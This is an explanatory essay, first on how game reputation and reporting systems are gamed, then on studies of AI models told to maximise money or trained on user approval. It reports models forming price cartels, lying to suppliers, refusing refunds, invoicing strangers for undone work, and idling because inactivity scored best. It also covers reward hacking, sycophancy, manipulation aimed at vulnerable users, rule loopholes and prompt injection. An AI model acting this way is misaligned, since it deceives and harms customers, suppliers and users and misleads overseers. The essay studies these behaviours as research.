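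This can be true even though Riot later admitted, in a post on its behaviour systems, that players often used Honor to acknowledge teammates who had played well. Riot matches players of similar skill, so a strong player is no more likely than a weak one to be the best in a given match. If everyone honoured the best player on their team, strong and weak players would receive equal amounts of Honor, and skill would look like a poor predictor of Honor although every vote had rewarded performance.

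Riot responded by letting players honour several people per match, including opponents. Opponents have no reason to thank someone for beating them, so their approval should be better evidence of good conduct than a teammate's. But players who can honour everybody lose nothing by agreeing to honour each other.

In December 2024 Riot tested five Honor levels with much larger rewards and penalties, according to bo3.gg's *New Changes to the Honor System in League of Legends* (2024). Players at the lowest level couldn't chat with opponents, or with anyone before or after a match, and the two lowest levels received no rewards for ranked play. GameRiv's *Massive Honor System Rework Coming To League of Legends In 2025* placed the change in the first season of 2025. Larger rewards make trading commendations more tempting, but Honor no longer depends only on other players' approval. Under Riot Games'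 *Updated Honor Rewards*, any disruptive behaviour the company detects lowers a player's Honor, even if it isn't serious enough to punish. A player who trades commendations but insults people can therefore still lose Honor if the software detects the insults.

### Avoiding the best player in Overwatch

Overwatch, Blizzard's team shooting game, came out in May 2016 with an "avoid this player" option, meant to help players escape harassment. One of the world's best players of Widowmaker, a sniper, soon complained about long waits for a match, and Blizzard found that hundreds of people had avoided him. The game's director, Jeff Kaplan, said in a post quoted by Gameranx that the player was a nice guy and that others just didn't want to play against him. According to Mein-MMO's *Overwatch*, when the game couldn't find a suitable match after several minutes, it relaxed its criteria and put him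 against complete beginners.

Blizzard announced in June 2016 that it would remove Overwatch's "avoid this player" option. It kept the opposite option, "prefer this player", which was working mostly as intended, according to Game Informer's *Blizzard Dumps Overwatch ’Avoid This Player’ Feature* (2016).

In 2018 Blizzard introduced a narrower version of the avoid option. According to Twinfinite's *Overwatch Getting “Avoid As Teammate” Feature*, players could avoid two people at a time, for up to seven days, and only as teammates. The restriction to teammates would have protected the Widowmaker player, because avoiding a strong opponent makes a player more likely to win but avoiding a strong teammate makes them less likely to. The limit of two wouldn't have protected him, because hundreds of people could each have chosen to avoid him. Teammates can still avoid players who are weak or choose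 unpopular characters. Blizzard also added endorsements that year, which players give one another after a match and can trade much as they traded Honor.

### How much to tell players

Valve, which develops Counter-Strike 2, gives each player a hidden score called Trust Factor and tries to match people with similar scores. Valve keeps the inputs secret, so players guess what they are. A Steam guide by a player called BocuNoc recommends linking a phone, choosing an avatar, playing other games and removing banned friends. One commenter thought the guide itself was an attempt to farm Steam points, like the joke reviews.

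If some of those guesses are right, they explain why Valve wants secrecy, since a cheat can choose an avatar in a minute. But secrecy also means that a player whose score is mistakenly low has no way to tell. Valve fixed problems with the system in April 2021, according to GINX TV's *CS:GO cheater problem intensifies as Valve fixes Trust Factor issues* (2021).

Whether a game's operator should keep its detection methods secret depends on what people would have to do to avoid being caught. If players learn that Riot punishes a certain insult, the easiest way to avoid punishment is to stop using it, which is what Riot wants. Blackburn and Kwak make a similar argument about feeders, who deliberately let the enemy kill them. A feeder who attacks the enemy a little to look innocent also does less harm to the team. But a bot's owner who learns that Jagex looks for a certain pattern of clicks can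 change the clicks and continue farming. Operators therefore have good reason to publish their standards for how people treat one another and to hide some of the clues they use to find bots.

Game companies can also explain an individual decision without revealing how they detected the offence. Riot's reform cards, for example, showed players what they had written. Explanations matter most for permanent bans because, as Kou (2021) notes in *Punishment and Its Discontents*, banned players lose their account and everything they bought for it. Players who file reports also deserve to know whether the company acts on them. Riot admitted in another post in its */dev* series that it had monitored reports of pre-match behaviour but had not introduced the punishments it promised.

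### Reports as a weapon

Dota 2, another Valve game, automatically muted players for a time once they had received enough reports of abusive communication. The developers said abuse had fallen significantly, but according to Blackburn and Kwak, players said that it continued and that people were using reports to harass innocent players.

Anyone with a large supply of accounts can sell reports or commendations in bulk. Counter-Strike has many bot accounts. Valve recently banned 970,000 of them, according to TweakTown's *Counter-Strike developer confirms nearly 1 million bots have been banned*, which attributes the botting to the valuable market in cosmetic items. Honest reports helped Valve's investigation.

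The Tribunal was fairly hard to attack with coordinated reports. Suppose it took 200 reports to bring a case. Four friends who always reported the same teammate could file only four per match, so they would have to play with their victim 50 times, and the game normally assigned teammates at random. They would then have to convince the jurors. Gold farmers in RuneScape don't have to wait for a match, because their bots stand in the same place all day and can all report anyone who attacks them.

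Some players believe this is happening. GamesRadar+ reports that one tested the idea with a new, low-level account used only to kill bots in the Revenant Caves, a dangerous area where players can take one another's belongings. The player recorded a 30-minute video of the kills, and Jagex then briefly banned the account. Several others said Jagex had banned them for the same alleged offence after they killed bots. GamesRadar+ found no public reply from Jagex, and noted that complaints about false bans often end with a Jagex moderator confirming that the player deserved the ban.

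This is weak evidence that reports caused the bans. The test account was new, did one thing repeatedly and kept receiving valuable items from known bots, so Jagex's software might have flagged it as part of a gold-farming group without any reports. Other victims came forward because they had read about the theory, and players who killed bots without being banned had no reason to post. A better test would use 20 similar new accounts, ten killing bots and ten killing ordinary players. If Jagex banned eight of the first group and one of the second, a difference at least that large in that direction would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. Even that result would not show whether the bans came from reports or from the bots' items, and only Jagex can look up who reported whom.

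### Giving some reporters more weight

An operator could make mass reporting harder by giving more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. Blackburn and Kwak mention earlier research that proposed this for crowdsourced work. In the simplest version, a report counts for the share of that person's earlier reports that staff upheld. Suppose a game suspends an account when its reports add up to 4:

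| Who reports the account | Past reports upheld | Simple count | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary players | 80% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Ten alts that file false reports | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ten alts that first report real bots | 90% | 10 | 9.0 |

Weighting stops the careless attacker in the second row but not the patient one in the third. If each of those ten alts has filed 50 reports and staff upheld 45, one false report lowers that alt's record only from 90% to 88%. The group could get 63 innocent players suspended before the group's total weight fell below 4, even if staff later overturned every suspension. Like the operators of EVE's player-run banks, it would build up a good record in order to exploit it. If the game counted each false report as ten, the group would have to stop after seven suspensions.

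The accuracy score also has to come from staff who examine the evidence. If the game counted a report as accurate whenever it led to a suspension, ten alternate accounts that reported together would confirm one another's reports, just as Tribunal jurors earned a good score by agreeing with the majority.

Operators could also give less weight to reports from accounts that usually act together, as Riot did with Honor from frequent partners. Ten alternate accounts that always report the same people would then count as little more than one person. This would be a little unfair to honest friends who play together and report the same cheaters. New players are harder to deal with, because giving their reports no weight would mean ignoring them when they are bullied, while giving them average weight would let an attacker gain influence by opening more accounts.

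## AI agents told to earn as much money as possible in simulated economies

Several groups now put AI models into simulated economies and tell them to earn as much money as possible. In the main experiments of 2026, researchers wrote this goal into the model's instructions and did not train the model on its earnings.

### Game worlds for agents

Google DeepMind's planning research in EVE Online is not about wealth, though most long plans in the game need ISK, its currency. The choice of server matters because agents on EVE's live server could take ISK from people, as the players who manipulated the loyalty-point formula did in 2012, while agents on a private copy of the game could take it only from one another.

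The open project *RS-SDK*, by loopwork, emulates RuneScape as it was in 2004, creating a separate world where a coding model can write programs that control a character. The project asks people not to play by hand on its public server, so every character there should be a bot. Characters learn skills faster than in the original game, and the random events that used to interrupt bots are switched off.

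Chat is off by default because other agents could use it for scams or prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a model reads. A person who sees "give me your sword" in the chat knows that it isn't an order from the game's developer, but a model may confuse other players' messages with its owner's orders because it receives both as text.

The server's leaderboard ranks characters by total level and time played, so it can't show whether prices have risen or whether the agents barter. Runaway inflation like that in the village example seems unlikely as long as levels are the goal, because coins push up prices only when somebody spends them, and an agent that wants levels can often gather its own materials instead of buying them. With chat off, agents also have no easy way to arrange a swap.

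*RuneBench* uses the same software to compare coding models. It originally scored them on the total experience (the points that raise a skill) they gained in a fixed time. Agents often won by picking a simple task and repeating it with as few stops as possible, much like a gold farmer's bot. To reward exploration, RuneBench now scores agents on their fastest rate of experience gain in any 15-second window.

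Suppose one agent earns 100 points every 15 seconds for half an hour. Another explores for 20 minutes, finds a better method and earns 250 points every 15 seconds for the last 10 minutes.

| | Total experience | Best 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Steady grinder | 120 × 100 = 12,000 | 100 |
| Explorer | 40 × 250 = 10,000 | 250 |

The change reverses the ranking. RuneBench reports that winning runs now use many locations and methods, so the change seems to have worked. Small samples make the comparisons between models noisy, however. The new score probably also has a weakness. If an agent could save up everything it can exchange for experience and exchange it all within 15 seconds, it would score very well without having found a better method.

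### A vending machine and a bank balance

The longest series of experiments with money comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that has AI models run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and customers may demand refunds at any time. In game-economy terms, customers are the faucet, and suppliers, refunds and a $2 daily fee are the sinks.

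According to its instructions, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. There is no deduction for deceiving suppliers or ignoring customers. The balance also excludes the cost of running the model, which can be several hundred dollars.

In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. They know that their competitors are AI models, but all go by human names that don't reveal which model is which. In the July 2026 round, they could also complain to "management", which always sent the same automatic reply and never intervened.

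*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes how a price agreement formed and failed in that round. All three models were paying $1.50 for a drink. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Water sales by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent Sol an angry email but decided not to report it, reasoning that Sol had been competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify it.

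Undercutting by a cent works because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine. Suppose 300 people a day want a drink:

| | Drinks Sol sells per day | Profit on each | Sol's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three charge $2.15 | 100 | $0.65 | $65 |
| Sol alone charges $2.14 | 300 | $0.64 | $192 |
| All three charge $2.14 | 100 | $0.64 | $64 |
| Price war, all charge $1.60 | 100 | $0.10 | $10 |

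By breaking the agreement, Sol gains $127 for each day its rivals take to respond. If they only match its price, Sol then loses $1 a day, so breaking the agreement is profitable. If they start a price war, Sol loses $55 a day compared with keeping the agreement, which wipes out the first day's gain in less than three days. To keep a cartel together, a model therefore has to make a credible threat of a price war.

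### Four months of results

Andon's earlier tests had found Claude models forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still formed price cartels, though less often, and did neither of the other two. In one run it considered whether anyone would report quiet price coordination, noted that the rules did not mention it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a competitor with a price war for leaving the agreement.

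When Opus 4.8 declined to join a cartel, its written reasoning was mostly about the risk of punishment. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written about honesty and ethics. Opus 4.8 was more like the players of early MMOs who maximised their gains but avoided anything that might get them banned, a kind of restraint that depends on somebody enforcing the rules.

In June, Claude Fable 5 went back to lying to suppliers about competing offers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 is more inclined to collude, because a gap at least that large in either direction would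 occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to do so.

Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it planned to present a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon tried to get it to. Andon tentatively suggests that the model avoided what was easy to detect rather than what was most harmful. Alternatively, the model may have refused because insurance fraud is a familiar crime with a clear name, while an email suggesting that everybody keep prices steady looks like ordinary business.

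The next model, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games that July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model made. Breaking a price agreement also tends to help customers, even though it is dishonest towards the other sellers.

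Days earlier, according to TechFeed, Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model that rarely deceives people across a wide range of tasks may still do so often in a contest where only money counts.

In a clear change from earlier results, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found that none of the three models colluded in their four Arena games, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. However, when it wanted a better deal from a new supplier, it quoted its previous distributor's prices at about 79% of what it had really been paying. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

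Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon used a fairly strict definition of a lie. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

All these models got the same kind of instruction, so most of the differences between them presumably come from how their developers trained them. A model's behaviour may also depend on which other agents it interacts with. A model that accepts cartels but never proposes them will not collude in a test where no other agent proposes one. In shared worlds run by the company Emergence AI, Claude agents committed crimes only when other models were present. Testing a model alone or with copies of itself could therefore miss part of what it would do in an MMO.

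### Does misconduct earn more?

If cheating paid well in the vending simulation, the models that cheated more should tend to finish with more money. These are the average balances of seven models that each ran a machine alone, along with the conduct Andon reported, some of which comes from the Arena. The entry for Claude Opus 4.7 relies on a summary of a talk by Andon's founders, published by dataqbs (2026).

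| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceived suppliers and customers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
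| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never colluded |

The two honest models averaged about $11,520 and the five others about $11,260. Honest models came first and last, which suggests that ability matters much more than willingness to cheat. With only two honest models, the comparison can't rule out a moderate advantage for either honest or dishonest models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* takes its results from Andon's leaderboard, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

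Opus 4.7 earned over $3,000 more than GPT-5.5 when each model ran a machine on its own, but according to dataqbs, GPT-5.5 won their competition with clean tactics. It also finished ahead of Fable 5, which kept proposing cartels. A model that refuses to fix prices can undercut those that have agreed to fix them.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but Andon's explanation for its poor results has little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty. It also paid suppliers about twice as much. Not lying could account for some of the difference in supplier payments, but being easy to cheat is a separate weakness.

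Individual lies sometimes worked. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. This would save $350 on 1,000 sodas. An honest model might have got the same discount by asking several suppliers, so we can't credit the whole saving to the lie.

Refusing refunds earned Opus 5 little. Across six Arena games, it refunded customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a game. Sol still won the July round, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000. If Opus 5 owed its customers as much as Sol paid, it gained about $108 a game by ignoring them, or 1.5% of its balance. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. There was indeed no clear penalty, so refusing would be attractive however small the gain. The simulation also ends after a year,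 so a model loses nothing by ruining its reputation in the last week, much like the operator of a player-run bank who is about to leave the game.

A better experiment would run one model many times with the same instruction to maximise its balance, and add a ban on lying and collusion in half of the runs. The difference in balances would show how much misconduct adds to that model's balance. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol can't show this, even though both come from OpenAI. Astra, the honest model, finished $1,087 ahead, but a year of simulation cost $810 with Astra and $104 with Sol, so an owner who paid those bills would have gained only $381 by choosing Astra.

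### Models that recognise the test

One objection to these results is that the models were only playing a game. A supplier in Vending-Bench is a program, and lying to it may be no worse than bluffing at poker. EVE players have stolen hundreds of billions of ISK with the developer's permission, and nobody takes this as evidence that they would steal real money. If a model can tell that it's in a simulation, its conduct there may reveal little about how it would run a real shop.

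The models' reasoning gives this objection some support. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation, and Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation. This awareness doesn't prove that the models would have behaved better in a real business, though. Fable 5 had also written that being in a simulation was no excuse for price-fixing.

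Recognising a test can also make a model more cautious. Claude Fable 5.2, tested in November, recalled from Andon's paper on the benchmark that each product had a reference price, base sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model spent the simulated year suspecting traps. When a supplier went out of business, the model thought somebody had arranged the closure, and it treated customers' complaints as test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. It finished 12th with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things.

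A model that recognises that it is in a simulation can score worse than it would in real life if it cheats because nobody is real, or better if it behaves well because it expects to be examined. Recognition also affects the model's balance, so Fable 5.2's $9,628 is a poor measure of how well it could run an actual vending machine.

The stronger reply to the objection is that an EVE player who steals ISK knows they're in a game, while a model has to guess whether the people it deals with are real. Emails from a real customer and a simulated one may look the same. If a model lies whenever it thinks it's in a simulation, and mistakes 2% of real businesses for simulations, 20 out of every 1,000 companies that use it will have an agent that lies on their behalf.

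### The same instruction with real money

In a real-economy experiment, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave the model an existing iPhone app, a computer and $350, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. Over 24 hours, the model lied, sent spam, gained five users and earned nothing.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them bulk messages. Most of the other models were deliberately idle for much of the time, in one case for over 40 hours in a row.

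Real strangers received real invoices, so the misconduct can't be explained by saying that everyone involved was simulated. A model might have believed that they were, but this does little to support the objection, because the strangers got the invoices either way.

Andon Labs' real-money test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had more careful rules. The rules, listed in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on November 30 and ran them for 77 hours. All 15 businesses lost money.

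| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$256 |

The winner, Astra, sold nothing. It calculated that inactivity was the most profitable strategy, spent little on advertising and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Andon considered this more pessimism than a conclusion from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). But a model that did nothing would have finished at $0 and beaten all three. Ranking by profit over three days rewards models for giving up, just as RuneBench's original score rewarded them for not exploring.

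Fable 5.2's losses came mostly from advertising. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 in total, or $155 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have led to about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue, so Fable 5.2 would nearly have broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

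The three models also differed in honesty. When a sign-up form asked for a date of birth, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. Gemini 4 Neon made up birth dates twice, and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2's refusal fits the idea that Claude models are more scrupulous when the consequences are real, but it is one decision, made by a newer model than the one that formed cartels in June. Andon had also banned the mass emailing that caused much of the trouble in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, so we can't tell how much of the better behaviour came from the models and how much from the rules.

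## AI models trained on human approval or on scored rules

Training changes the model itself, unlike an instruction to make money such as the one in Vending-Bench, and habits that earned a reward in training can carry over into later conversations. Researchers and companies have trained models on people's approval, on simulated sales and votes, and on points awarded under written rules. Many of these models learned to deceive people or exploit loopholes, though the size of the effect varies a lot.

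### From a click to a reward

Most chatbots let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or something similar, but few users do, so a developer can't expect a rating on every answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta predicted ratings for its Meta AI chatbot, where users put a heart on about one in every 1,000 replies. The researchers trained a second model on a million past replies, 100,000 of which had hearts, to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. The main model then wrote several answers to each prompt, the second model scored them, and training made the main model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one.

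The main model therefore learned from predicted hearts. A heart is only a rough proxy for a reply's usefulness, and the prediction adds a second proxy that can also be wrong. For example, Meta's second model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it marked down justified refusals because users seldom give those a heart.

Developers normally combine a signal like this with others, such as scores for accuracy and safety, and the weights can change which answer scores highest. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the predicted thumbs-up score is 0.4 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

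| Share of the reward that comes from thumbs-up ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer until the share passes about 29%, then favours the flattering one. A developer who raised the share gradually might see no problem for a while, then a sudden change in which answer training favours.

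### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI seems to have crossed a line of this kind. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model's answers were sycophantic, meaning aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their own good. They flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

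OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the ratings are a likely cause but not the only possible one.

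OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results with those from the old version. The users seemed to like the update. But the A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. Those ratings would have gone up whether the answers had become better or just more flattering.

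The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then changed its review process so that problems with personality, reliability and deception could block a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. The policy is sensible but hard to follow, because it requires staff to act on an impression and hold back a version that customers appear to like. In its first explanation, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can mislead because a user rates a reply within seconds but may only discover weeks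 later that its encouragement was bad advice.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced much worse behaviour in a simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the model on them, and then let it talk to more users. They tried four settings:

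| What the user wanted | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking, which failed because of an error | An apparent success | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Trying it and having a good time | To leave out the dangers |
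| An opinion on a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These results are not very surprising, since the researchers had deliberately created users who rewarded bad answers. In the more important experiment, they changed the first setting so that only 2% of users could be won over by harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It told them apart by clues in their background, such as signs that they depended heavily on the chatbot, even when the background did not describe them as gullible.

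Average ratings can't reveal this kind of targeting. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up 70% of the time, however the model behaves. The other 20 used to do so 30% of the time, and now do so 90% of the time because the model tells them what they want to hear. The overall rate rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, which looks like a modest improvement. If 2% of ChatGPT's users had been this vulnerable in April 2025, 10 million people would have been at risk.

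Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The researchers then mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to stop the harmful encouragement, though they improved the model's test scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to discourage people from making them, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

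Llama-3-8B and the Gemma 2 models that the team also tested are now old and small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a current model would behave like this. But the conditions it depended on are still common. Some users reward bad advice, and a model can learn to identify them, which newer models presumably do better. All the users in the experiment were simulated, so evidence from real people is still missing.

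### Hearts from real users

Meta's work on hearts is the closest follow-up with real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama model that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, then tested each version on at least a million prompts from randomly chosen Meta AI users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
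|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. It sometimes said goodbye when a user had only just said hello, and with the highest weight it could say goodbye in reply after reply. League of Legends players similarly ask for Honor at the end of a match, when approval is easy to get.

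The goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts, though. The highest weight added about 280 hearts and 20,800 goodbyes per million replies. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to get a heart. Even if the extra goodbyes earned hearts at that rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. The rest presumably came from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone. An engineer can spot a model that keeps saying goodbye, but it is harder to tell whether a warmer model is pleasanter or more sycophantic. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where that difference matters most.

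Meta did not report the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. This is only partly reassuring, because the published checks covered tone, length and average scores, which wouldn't necessarily reveal harm to a small minority.

Another option is to drop the second model and train directly on what users do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender, argues that this reduces reward hacking because the signals come from real preferences. In a live test, training on user feedback increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a model's predictions. This removes errors in the predictions, but people can watch videos they later wish they hadn't, and watch time doesn't measure that regret.

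A model can also improve its results by changing what people ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot in a live A/B test could suggest easy follow-up tasks or discourage hard ones. If it succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and half the requests are hard, its success rate is 65%. If it steers users until only a fifth are hard, the rate rises to 80%, although it is no better at either kind of request. The simulated booking agent did much the same when it talked people out of a trip.

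### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Most businesses care more about sales than about thumbs-up ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch for a real product, a campaign statement for a real candidate, or a social media post about a real news story. Twenty AI-played customers, voters or readers said which version they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version and, in one variant of the method, also on the audience's reasons. They had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

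Here are the results of that second version. The gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against the original model. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or spread disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
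| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, usually from a low level. The most dramatic figure in the paper, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's increase in deceptive sales pitches, from about 23 in 1,024 to 27, is too small to mean much, because three separate checks of the original model gave counts ranging from 18 to 26. The abstract sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods.

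The results only partly support the title's suggestion that the models succeeded by becoming less honest. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive without selling noticeably better. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Populist language increased with both audiences.

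The invented details were often small. One trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention, and another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. The simulated audience could not check these details because it saw only the competing messages. Second Life's residents had the same problem when they rated builders whose work they had never seen. If customers could have returned a case that wasn't silicone, the model might have learned to be more careful.

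In a separate test, people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. This shows that the trained model's pitches were more persuasive, but not that the false claims made them so.

### SocioHack: loopholes in written rules

The players who exploited EVE's loyalty points in 2012 found the weakness by reading the formula before it took effect. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to do the same with laws and contracts. Their benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 rule systems. For 32, the researchers took real rules, such as those for drug patents, airline tickets and the NBA salary cap, and removed the amendments that closed known loopholes. The other 40 are invented, half in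 realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

The model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan for earning as many points as possible, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a list hidden from the first model, works out their consequences and adds up the points. Whenever a plan successfully exploits a loophole, Gemini also writes a patch to close it, and later plans must comply with that patch.

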